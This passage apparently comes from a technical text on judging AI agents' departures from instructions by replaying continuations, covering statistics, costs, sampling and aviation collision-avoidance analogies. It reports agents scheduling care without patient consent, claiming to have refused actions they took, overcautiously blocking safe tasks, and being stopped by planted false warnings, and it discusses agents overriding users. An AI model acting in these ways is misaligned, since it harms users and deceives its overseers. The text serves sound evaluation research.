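The deployment record also lacks the later events that would have followed from a different choice by the agent. The investigator can copy into the replay events that would have happened anyway, such as a regional power cut, but not those that depend on what the agent did. If the agent had deleted the volume, the company might have discovered that its backups had been failing for months and repaired them in time to prevent a larger loss in the spring. A one-week replay would count the outage that week but not the loss that the repair prevented. Waiting longer in the real world would not show whether the company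 would have found the problem, because the agent never deleted the volume.

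## How many reruns are needed and what they cost

The storage example assumes that the 60% and 20% rates of harm are known. In practice, an investigator has to estimate them from a limited number of continuations, each of which costs money.

### Precision for a single departure

Suppose the investigator runs 40 continuations per branch, and harm follows in 24 of the compliance runs and 8 of the departure runs. The estimated averted harm is 60 − 20 = 40 points. If c and d are the two rates as fractions, and n is the number of continuations per branch, a 95% interval for the averted harm is approximately

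(c − d) ± 1.96 × √[(c(1 − c) + d(1 − d)) / n]

The square root is 0.10, so the interval runs from about 20 to 60 points. The departure almost certainly lowered the risk, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs. With five runs per branch, the number Canale and Soulis used, the same rates would give an interval from −15 to 95 points.

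The estimate for the real episode is even less precise. At these rates, the chance that compliance would have caused harm is at least 50%, but with 40 runs per branch, the 95% interval for that lower bound is about 25% to 67%.

The formula fails when a branch's runs produce no harm, because it treats that branch's rate as exactly zero. Shah's software avoids this by using the Wilson interval for each rate. For zero harms in n runs, an exact rule gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n) as the upper 95% limit on the true rate. This limit is about 7% after 40 harmless runs, and it takes 299 harmless runs to bring it below 1%. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* applies the same rule to its snapshots. On one dataset, 20,480 restorations without a mismatch give an upper limit of 0.015% on the mismatch rate.

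To plan a replay, the investigator can guess the two rates and work out how many runs would probably reveal the difference. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that four in five studies of that size would find a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. This needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [c(1 − c) + d(1 − d)] / (c − d)²

| Harm after complying | Harm after departing | Runs needed per branch |
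|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 5% | 1% | 280 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1,460 |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 14,700 |

Zhang measured how the consistency of replay results changes with the number of continuations. At each of 172 points in simulated household tasks, Zhang compared the agent's own action with four alternatives, running two independent sets of 16 continuations per action, or 27,520 in all. Results from one continuation per action in the first set had a correlation of 0.24 with results from the full second set. Using all 16 from the first set raised the correlation to 0.74. Sixteen continuations per action were enough to show a pattern across many decisions, but only three of the 172 comparisons were clearly different from zero, so they rarely showed whether an individual action was better or worse than its alternatives.

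### Rare and severe harms

Suppose deleting the volume has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss, so the expected loss is $5,000. Forty compliance runs can't produce an estimate close to that. There is a 96% chance that none of them ends in a loss, which gives an estimate of $0. If one run does end in a loss, the estimate is $125,000 per run, which is 25 times too high.

Sometimes the investigator can create the rare condition on purpose. Suppose the records are at risk only while the provider's restore service is down, which happens 1% of the time. If the investigator runs 40 continuations with the service down and 24 end in harm, the estimated overall rate of harm is 60% of 1%, or 0.6%.

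Splitting is a more general technique, useful when a harm develops in stages. Suppose a permanent loss requires that nobody notices the deletion on the first day, that the restore then fails, and that nobody finds another copy. If each has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the overall rate is 0.1%. The investigator would proceed as follows:

1. Run 200 continuations to the end of the first day. In about 20, nobody has noticed.
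2. Save those 20 states and restart each one ten times. The restore fails in about 20 of the 200 new runs.
3. Save those 20 states and restart each ten times again. About 20 of these runs end in permanent loss.
4. Multiply the three shares, 20/200 × 20/200 × 20/200, to get 0.1%.

This takes 600 partial runs and produces about 20 losses to study, whereas 600 complete runs would probably produce one or none. In the ideal case, the estimate is as precise as one from about 7,400 complete runs, but the actual precision is lower because runs restarted from the same state share a history.

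Splitting does not help if the harm happens in one step, such as a command that erases the volume and its backups together. It also can't correct for an inaccurate sandbox. If the true chance at each stage is 20%, the overall rate is 0.8%, eight times the estimate, and adding more runs won't fix that error.

### The cost of one replay

The cost of replaying a departure is approximately

cost = P + S + 2n × (A + E + O + rH)

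P is the cost of preparing and checking the sandbox, and S is the cost of storing the snapshot. The other costs are per continuation: A for the agent's model, E for the environment, O for the outcome check, and H for a human review, which only a share r of the runs receive.

A long continuation is expensive mainly because the model usually rereads its whole context at every step. Suppose the context contains 30,000 tokens at the departure point, each step adds 1,000, and the agent takes 50 more steps. The model then reads about 2.7 million tokens and writes perhaps 20,000. At $1 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, this costs about $3. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for recently read text, the cost falls to about 50 cents. Using language models to play customers and colleagues costs extra.

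Here is the formula applied to the storage example, with 40 continuations per branch. The prices are illustrative round figures, not any provider's rates.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and checking the sandbox | 10 hours at $60 | $600 |
| Snapshot storage | 500 GB for three months at $0.05 per GB per month | $75 |
| Agent's model | 80 runs at $3 | $240 |
| Environment | 80 runs of two hours at $0.50 per hour | $80 |
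| Outcome check | 80 runs at $0.05 | $4 |
| Human review | 8 runs, 15 minutes each at $60 per hour | $120 |
| **Total** | | **$1,119** |

More than half of this cost is staff time spent before the first continuation starts. With 280 runs per branch, the total rises to about $3,800. Telling a 0.1% rate from a 0.02% rate takes 14,700 runs per branch, which brings the total to about $164,000.

### Costs that researchers have measured

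The most detailed figures come from Li and colleagues, who use replay to train coding agents. For each original run, their software selects up to four decisions, tries a different action at each, and continues the run once from there to the end. Training on 24,000 original runs took 321 hours of computing on H100 chips, compared with 188 hours without replay. The original runs took 164 of the 321 hours, the replays took 133, and updating the model took 24.

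That comes to at least five seconds of chip time per replayed continuation, so 80 would take about seven minutes. Li and colleagues used a small model and tasks of at most 50 steps, and a program scored each result immediately. A replay covering a simulated week on a large commercial model would cost much more.

In a batch of 64 original runs, replay added 71 seconds, of which copying and restoring the environment took 36, running the agent afterwards took 28 and tests took 6. Running several continuations from one point can be efficient because they share a snapshot. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), another training method, counts the snapshot's overhead once per branch point rather than once per continuation.

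These figures exclude the tasks that Li and colleagues dropped for inconsistent test results. A company has to keep departures whose reruns give different results, and it needs more continuations to judge them.

Their results show that replay was worthwhile for training, since the agent trained with it solved 41.7% of test tasks and the one trained without it solved 36.7% after the same time on the same hardware. In a smaller experiment, the benefit disappeared when replay required four times the resources. Neither result shows whether replay is worthwhile for judging departures, where the benefit is a more accurate record of what an agent prevented.

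Reruns can still take fewer agent calls than live tests. When Zhao and colleagues tested safety rules, targeted reruns used 15% as many, given an existing log.

### Choosing which departures to replay

Replaying 1,000 departures at $1,119 each would cost over $1.1 million. A company that replays only the most alarming ones will save money but overestimate how much harm its agents prevent. It can avoid this bias by choosing departures at random and recording the probability each one had of being chosen.

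Suppose 100 of the 1,000 departures involved customer data and 900 were minor. The company replays half of the first group and 5% of the second:

| Group | Departures | Replayed | Harms averted in replayed cases | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data | 100 | 50 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Minor | 900 | 45 | 1.8 | 20 | 36 |

The estimate for the year is 66 averted harms. Without the weights, the company would multiply the average over the 95 replays by 1,000 and get 177.

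*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* combines this weighting with a prediction for every case. The paper applies it to decisions in training, but it works for departures too. Before any replay, a model predicts the averted harm d for each departure. If the company does not replay a departure, the prediction stands. If it does, with selection probability q and measured averted harm D, the estimate becomes

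d + (D − d) / q

On average this gives the right total even if the predictions are poor, provided that the company finalizes them before seeing the replay results. The company also has to record the selection probability it actually uses. If it records 10% but selects with a probability of 5%, half of the prediction error remains on average.

The corrected figure for one departure can be absurd. If the prediction is 0.3, the replay gives 0.4 and the selection probability is 5%, the corrected figure is 0.3 + 0.1/0.05 = 2.3 averted harms from a single departure. The company should use such figures only in totals and judge each departure by its replay result, which is 0.4 here.

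Good predictions reduce the noise in the total but cannot remove it. The paper proves that the variance of each corrected figure is

σ²/q + (1/q − 1) × (prediction error)²

where σ² is the variance of the replay result itself. A perfect predictor eliminates the second term and leaves the first. With a minimum selection probability of 5%, the largest 1% of corrections carried 26% of the total weight in one set of training decisions, so a few unlucky replays could have dominated the result.

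To get the most precise total for a fixed budget, the same paper makes the probability of selecting a case proportional to the square root of its importance divided by its cost. For departures, this means multiplying the stakes by the prediction's likely error and dividing by the square root of the cost. A departure with ten times the stakes should be ten times as likely to be replayed, and one that costs four times as much to replay should be half as likely. The company should always replay the few departures that could have led to disaster and give every other departure some chance of selection.

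This refinement had a modest measured benefit. In an artificial environment with known answers, concentrating replays reduced the error in the training signal by 7% compared with spreading them evenly, but slightly increased the average error per decision. On one training task, at the largest computing budget, spreading them evenly produced the better agent. A company without a reliable predictor can probably do well enough by sorting departures into a few groups by severity and sampling at random within each.

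### Predicting where a replay will matter

Better predictions may come from the structure of the log. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a small model to predict which events in a run would most change the outcome if removed. It uses 13 features, such as how many later events depend on an event and how uncertain the agent was, and needs no replay once trained. On kinds of run absent from its training data, its five guesses included on average 93% of the most important events, compared with 73% for an earlier linear version.

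This is promising for a company that can run only a few replays, but Cha and colleagues acknowledge that actual replay does better when the budget is large. Their replays were deterministic, so chance did not affect the outcomes, and most of their runs came from adapted question-answering and coding datasets. They also ranked events within a single run by their effect on the outcome, whereas a company has to rank departures from different runs by their effect on harm.

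The evidence is weaker for an agent that acts partly at random. In 30 failed runs, Zhang intervened at the agent's least confident step. This raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points more than intervening at a random step, but the uncertainty interval ran from −2 to 13 points, so choosing the step by confidence may not have helped.

### Dividing the runs and deciding when to stop

A company that wants a verdict on one departure should spend its runs there. If it wants an average over many, it should replay more departures with fewer runs each, up to the point where preparing sandboxes becomes too expensive. The best number of runs per branch is

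n = √[(F/V) × (W/B)]

where F is the fixed cost per departure, V is the cost of one pair of runs, W is the variance of the difference within a pair, and B is the variance of the true effect between departures. In the example, F is $675, V is $11.10 and W is 0.4. If B is 0.1, the answer is about 16.

Checking the results after every few runs and stopping once the difference looks significant raises the false positive rate. With five equally spaced checks at the usual 5% significance level, about 14% of departures that made no difference would appear to have had an effect. Requiring a level of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall rate back to 5%.

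Stopping early also exaggerates the effect, because a replay is most likely to stop when chance has widened the gap between the branches. One remedy is to run ten continuations per branch, use them only to decide whether the departure deserves more runs, and estimate the effect from the later runs alone. If the company also needs a total across departures, each case's selection probability has to include the chance that it was continued, so the company could, for example, continue a random share of the unpromising cases.

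The company should not cancel continuations because they are taking too long. A run in which the agent struggles for hours to recover a deleted volume may be the kind that ends in harm, so cancelling it would make compliance look safer than it is. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* runs every selected replay to completion and records any overspending, which came to about 2% of the replay budget in its main setting.

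## Counting a departure as a save, a failure or neither

A replay produces an estimate of averted harm and an interval around it. To use this result in its reliability figures, a company has to classify the departure as a save, a failure or neither. It should choose the rule for classifying departures before it runs the replay. Otherwise someone who likes the agent can pick a rule afterwards that counts the departure as a save.

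The rule needs a margin, which is the smallest difference in harm that the company cares about. If handling a departure takes $200 of staff time and an outage costs $2,000, a departure has to lower the chance of an outage by 10 percentage points to pay for itself, so 10 points is a sensible margin. The verdict then depends on where the 95% interval for averted harm lies:

- If all of it is above 10 points, the departure is a save.
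- If all of it is below −10 points, the departure is a failure.
- If all of it is between −10 and 10 points, the departure had no effect worth counting.
- In any other case, the replay has not settled the question.

Here is the rule applied to the storage volume, with invented results for four replays:

| Replay | Harm after deleting | Harm after skipping | Interval for averted harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
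| Original example | 24 of 40 runs | 8 of 40 | 20 to 60 points | Save |
| Original example, fewer runs | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −15 to 95 | Not settled |
| Colleague on duty to check deletions | 84 of 400 | 80 of 400 | −5 to 7 | No effect |
| Working backup | 4 of 200 | 40 of 200 | −24 to −12 | Failure |

"No effect" and "not settled" both count as neither a save nor a failure, but a company should count them separately. The replay with five runs per branch has the same rates of harm as the first one but is less precise. Showing that a departure had no effect takes many runs. If the true rate of harm is 20% in both branches, an 80% chance of reaching a verdict of "no effect" requires about 340 runs per branch. A company with a small budget will therefore have many unsettled cases, and it should publish how many.

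A save by this rule means that departing lowered the average risk, not that it prevented this particular loss. For the stronger claim, a company could require the whole interval for the probability of necessity to be above 50%. The original example fails this test with 40 runs per branch. It would pass if the investigator found that no backup ran and that deletion causes harm in 90% of runs.

To measure the total harm its agents averted, the company should add up the estimates rather than count the verdicts. Ten departures that each averted 0.15 outages might all remain unsettled, so counting verdicts would give zero saves even though the departures averted 1.5 outages in total.

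### How aviation engineers count near-collisions

Aviation engineers have long sorted simulated encounters in a similar way. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a device in airliners that tracks nearby aircraft. Fifteen to 35 seconds before a predicted collision, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes simulations that run each encounter twice from identical starting conditions, once with TCAS and once without.

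*Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7* (Chludzinski, 1999) calls the encounter without TCAS the "planned encounter" and uses it to distinguish near-collisions that TCAS failed to prevent from those it caused. *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith, 2009) gives counts for a large set of simulated encounters between two aircraft. A near-collision means the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

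| Near-collision without TCAS? | Near-collision with TCAS? | Name | Count | Equivalent for a departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Resolved | 39,711 | Save |
| Yes | Yes | Unresolved | 316 | No effect |
| No | Yes | Induced | 203 | Failure |

The usual summary is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. These counts give a ratio of (316 + 203) / (39,711 + 316), or about 1.3%. In the storage example, the ratio is 20/60, or one third.

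The three counts are more informative about departures than the risk ratio. The ratio adds induced near-collisions to unresolved ones, so it cannot show how often the device caused harm. It also does not reflect how common the danger was. A departure that lowers the risk from 0.6% to 0.2% has the same ratio as one that lowers it from 60% to 20%, but averts a hundredth as much harm.

A simulation can easily underestimate induced harm if it leaves someone out. When Billingsley and colleagues added a third aircraft to the encounters, the number of induced near-collisions rose from 203 to 1,055, because avoiding one aircraft can bring a plane close to another. A replay of the storage episode could also underestimate induced harm if it simulated the customer whose records are on the volume but not the customers who share the disk.

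Using a margin also has a precedent. Chludzinski describes 14 groups of induced near-collisions, all from encounters with at least 250 feet of planned vertical separation. TCAS therefore made a clear difference in these cases, rather than merely reducing a separation of 101 feet to 99. But the simulation deliberately used difficult encounters, so its counts do not show how often such cases happen in real flights.

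A proposed change to TCAS was tested in encounters where one crew did not follow its TCAS instruction. Of the encounters that the change affected, 92% ended with more vertical separation, but only 22% were what Kuchar and Drumm call "saves", meaning that the old version led to a near-collision and the new one did not. In 2%, the change caused a near-collision. Most of the improvements therefore did not prevent a near-collision, although extra separation is still worth having.

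Sorting encounters like this is simple when each version runs once and chance plays no part. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) examined what happens when sensors and pilots vary. The usual method simulates each encounter once with perfect sensors and corrects for altimeter errors afterwards. Stroeve included the errors in the simulation and ran each encounter 20 times. In encounters where aircraft turned or changed their rate of climb, the usual method gave a risk of near-collision that was 5% to 7% lower for TCAS and 9% to 39% lower for ACAS Xa, a newer system intended to replace it.

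The correction fails because a small altimeter error can change the instruction. In one encounter where only one crew responded, the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically in one run and 53 feet apart in another. Thirteen of the 20 runs were near-collisions, so a single run could have put the encounter in either category.

Pilots' responses affected the results more than sensors did. When all crews responded in the standard way, TCAS left at most 0.4% of the near-collisions unresolved. When each crew had a 10% chance of ignoring its first instruction and never changed its mind, TCAS left between 1.1% and 2.0% unresolved. This suggests that an investigator with limited time should make the simulated people realistic before the simulated instruments.

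### Errors or adaptations

Safety researchers disagree about how to classify a departure from procedure. Human reliability analysis, which engineers developed largely for nuclear power plants, treats it as an error. Analysts estimate the probability of each type of error by dividing the number of times it occurred by the number of opportunities to make it, and then calculate how errors could combine to cause an accident.

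The division matters for AI agents too. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, recorded 8,440 failures. In 77% of them an agent did too little, by omitting a required action or missing a minimum, and in 21% it did something forbidden or exceeded a limit. Omissions were more common mainly because agents had over three times as many opportunities for them. The failure rates were much closer, with agents breaking 24% of the rules that required something and 21% of the rules that forbade something.

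Resilience engineering, a later school of thought, holds that procedures never cover every situation, so people keep systems safe by adjusting what they do. The same adjustments usually lead to success and occasionally to an accident. On this view, a count of departures is a poor measure of safety because it includes the adjustments that prevented accidents.

Pilots' responses to TCAS offer some support for both schools. Kuchar and Drumm studied instructions to climb in the Boston area and found that pilots moved the opposite way in 24% of cases. They believe some of these pilots could see the other aircraft and decided they did not need to climb, which may have been reasonable. But in simulations of European airspace, the risk ratio was about 0.02 when both crews followed their instructions and 0.23 when one did not respond. The simulations are good evidence that ignoring TCAS is dangerous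 on average, but weaker evidence against informed departures, because the simulated crews had no reason for ignoring the instruction.

Sometimes it is unclear which action is the departure. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, an air traffic controller told a Russian crew to descend while their collision avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb. They descended, obeying one instruction and departing from the other. The crew of the other aircraft also descended, as their own TCAS instructed, and the collision killed 71 people. International procedures now require pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicts with a controller, unless that would endanger the aircraft. An AI agent can face the same conflict between instructions from a user, an employer and a written policy, so the company has to decide which instruction takes priority before it counts departures.

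Replay can settle part of this disagreement. A company can replay a random sample of departures from one procedure. If most were saves, the procedure is probably bad and counting departures as errors is misleading. If most were failures, counting them as errors was fair.

Replay can't show what happens when departures become a habit. TCAS coordinates its instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, which works only if each crew can expect the other to comply. A departure that does no harm in a replay may still lead other people or agents to stop relying on the procedure. Replay also misses the adjustments that people and agents make within their instructions, because those adjustments involve no departure to reverse.

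Some procedures protect something that the final state does not show. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange medical care for patients. In its seven hard scenarios, agents achieved every required outcome in 52 runs, but they broke a rule about permissions in all 52. Across the whole benchmark, some agents scheduled care without the patient's permission. A replay that checks only whether the patient got an appointment would record no harm, so the outcome check has to count the missing consent as a harm in itself.

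These rule-breaking runs don't look like shortcuts either. Runs that achieved every outcome but broke a rule took 80 steps, while runs that kept to the rules took 56. Agents had also read the guidance on consent in 76% of runs, so their departures are hard to explain as sensible responses to a gap in the rules.

### Whether outcome or conduct should earn the credit

An agent that randomly skips volumes it was told to delete will occasionally skip one that holds the only copy of some records. Replay will correctly count this as a save, but it is no reason to trust the agent more. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, find the same problem in ordinary benchmarks. One benchmark compares the final state of a database with the correct state, so an agent that guesses a missing record number correctly scores as well as one that checked.

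It is better to record outcome and conduct separately. The outcome should go into the company's record of how much harm its agents averted. Conduct should decide how much credit the agent gets, both in training and in decisions about what it may do unsupervised, because good judgement, unlike luck, is likely to carry over to the next episode.

One objection is that people have to write the standard for good conduct, and an agent may learn to meet it with well-written excuses. Replay can check for this. If departures that meet the standard avert no more harm on average than those that fail it, the standard measures the wrong thing.

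Research on disobedient machines suggests what a standard could contain. In Mirsky's five-step model, the agent keeps its standing goals in view, works out what the person wants now, infers how the person plans to get it, checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing goals, and then mediates. It can mediate by proposing another plan, asking a question or overriding the person. The storage agent's standing goal is to keep customer data safe, and the instruction is meant to free up space, so the agent might offer to copy the volume before deleting it. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) expresses part of this model mathematically as a game between a human leader and a follower that may disobey to keep the leader safe.

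Slavkovik and colleagues add that the reasons for a refusal should show why another decision was not possible. They would let a user override a refusal that protects only that user, but not one that protects other people, who have not agreed to the risk. By this rule, a manager could not simply overrule the storage agent if customers would bear the loss. The quality of the agent's evidence then matters more, because a mistaken refusal would be harder to reverse.

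Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a standard that is easier to measure, called informed abstention. Before a risky action, the agent pauses if it lacks necessary information, cannot confirm the state of the system, or has no clear authority. It names what is missing, and then asks for it, runs one limited check, or hands the decision to a person. They score agents on three rates together:

- the share of hazardous actions that the agent blocks
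- the share of safe, authorized tasks that it completes
- the share of its blocks that come with a specific reason

One study tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 62% of the hazardous actions but completed only 29% of the safe tasks. Written instructions to pause before risky actions sharply reduced some models' completion of safe tasks, with GPT-4o's falling from 79% to 4%. When a separate program checked each tool call instead, GPT-4o blocked 90% of hazardous actions and completed 92% of safe tasks. With only 24 safe scenarios, each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points, but a drop from 79% to 4% is too large to be due to chance.

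Recording outcome and conduct in separate columns makes the awkward cases easier to handle. An agent that had good reasons to skip a volume deserves credit even if skipping it prevented no harm because there was a backup the agent could not see. In that case, the company should give the agent access to the list of backups. Google's safety drivers also deserve credit for their 69 takeovers, although only 13 prevented a contact.

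If an agent saves the only copy of some records because it misread the volume's name, the save stays in the total but earns the agent no credit. Its developers should fix the misreading before it leads the agent to delete the wrong volume.

A departure prompted by a false warning is harder to judge. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) shows that attackers can stop an agent from doing legitimate work by planting invented warnings in documents it reads. General instructions to be cautious can make agents more vulnerable to this. Xiao concludes that evaluators should check whether agents were justified in holding back, as well as whether their actions were safe.

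Suppose an agent reads a text file on the storage volume warning that deletion would break the law, and stops. If the warning is false, a faithful replay will show that stopping prevented no harm. But an investigator who believes the warning and builds the legal penalty into the sandbox will count the departure as a save. The investigator must check the warning against a reliable record, such as the company's own list of legal holds. If the agent could have checked that list and didn't, it acted poorly. If it couldn't, it should have asked a person, and it deserves credit if it did, even though the warning was false.

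A false warning also gives the agent a specific reason to cite, so a conduct standard that requires only a stated reason would reward the agent for being deceived.

### Two ways to distort the total

A company can make its agents look good by replaying only the departures that seem impressive. For example, its agents might make 200 departures in a year, of which 60 are saves, 20 are failures and 120 have no effect. If a manager replays only the 50 with the most convincing explanations, the result might be 40 saves, 1 failure and 9 with no effect. Even if all 50 verdicts are right, the company would report that 80% of departures were saves when the true figure is 30%.

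Failures are especially likely to be missed, because many begin with a harmless instruction that nobody thinks worth investigating. Stroeve notes the same problem with TCAS. Simulating only encounters that were heading for a near-collision cannot reveal near-collisions that the system induces, so the analyst also has to simulate encounters that were safe as planned. Likewise, a random sample of departures has to include the ones that look pointless.

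The other distortion comes from looking only at departures. Some of the worst decisions are missed departures, where the agent complied and should not have. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, agents were right in 81% of tasks where they should act and in 59% of tasks where they should hold back. In some of the second group, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead after receiving the warning sign in a tool's reply.

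Agents' own reports are a poor way to find departures or missed departures. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then claimed to have refused. In another 18%, they did not take it but never said they were refusing. Searching the agents' final messages for refusals would misclassify both groups, so the company should search the record of tool calls.

Leaving out missed departures can reverse a comparison between two agents. In this invented example, each agent receives 40 instructions that it should not follow, among many harmless ones:

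| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | 50 | 20 |
| Saves | 30 | 18 |
| Failures | 5 | 1 |
| No effect | 15 | 1 |
| Missed departures | 10 | 22 |

Agent A prevented harm in 30 of the 40 dangerous cases, and agent B in only 18. If all the harms are equally serious, agent A is still ahead by 25 to 17 after subtracting failures. Agent B looks better if the company counts only departures, because 90% of its departures were saves, compared with 60% of agent A's.

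An investigator can look for missed departures by restoring an episode in which the agent complied and forcing the agent to depart. The agent may have had several ways to depart, so the investigator has to choose one in advance, such as asking the owner and waiting. The company should start with the compliant episodes that ended in harm, because it can already identify them from the log. It should also replay a random sample of the rest, since some of those may have ended well only by luck.

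The sample has to be large to give a useful answer. If a company replays 95 of 950 compliant episodes and finds two missed departures, the best estimate for all 950 is 20, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 70.
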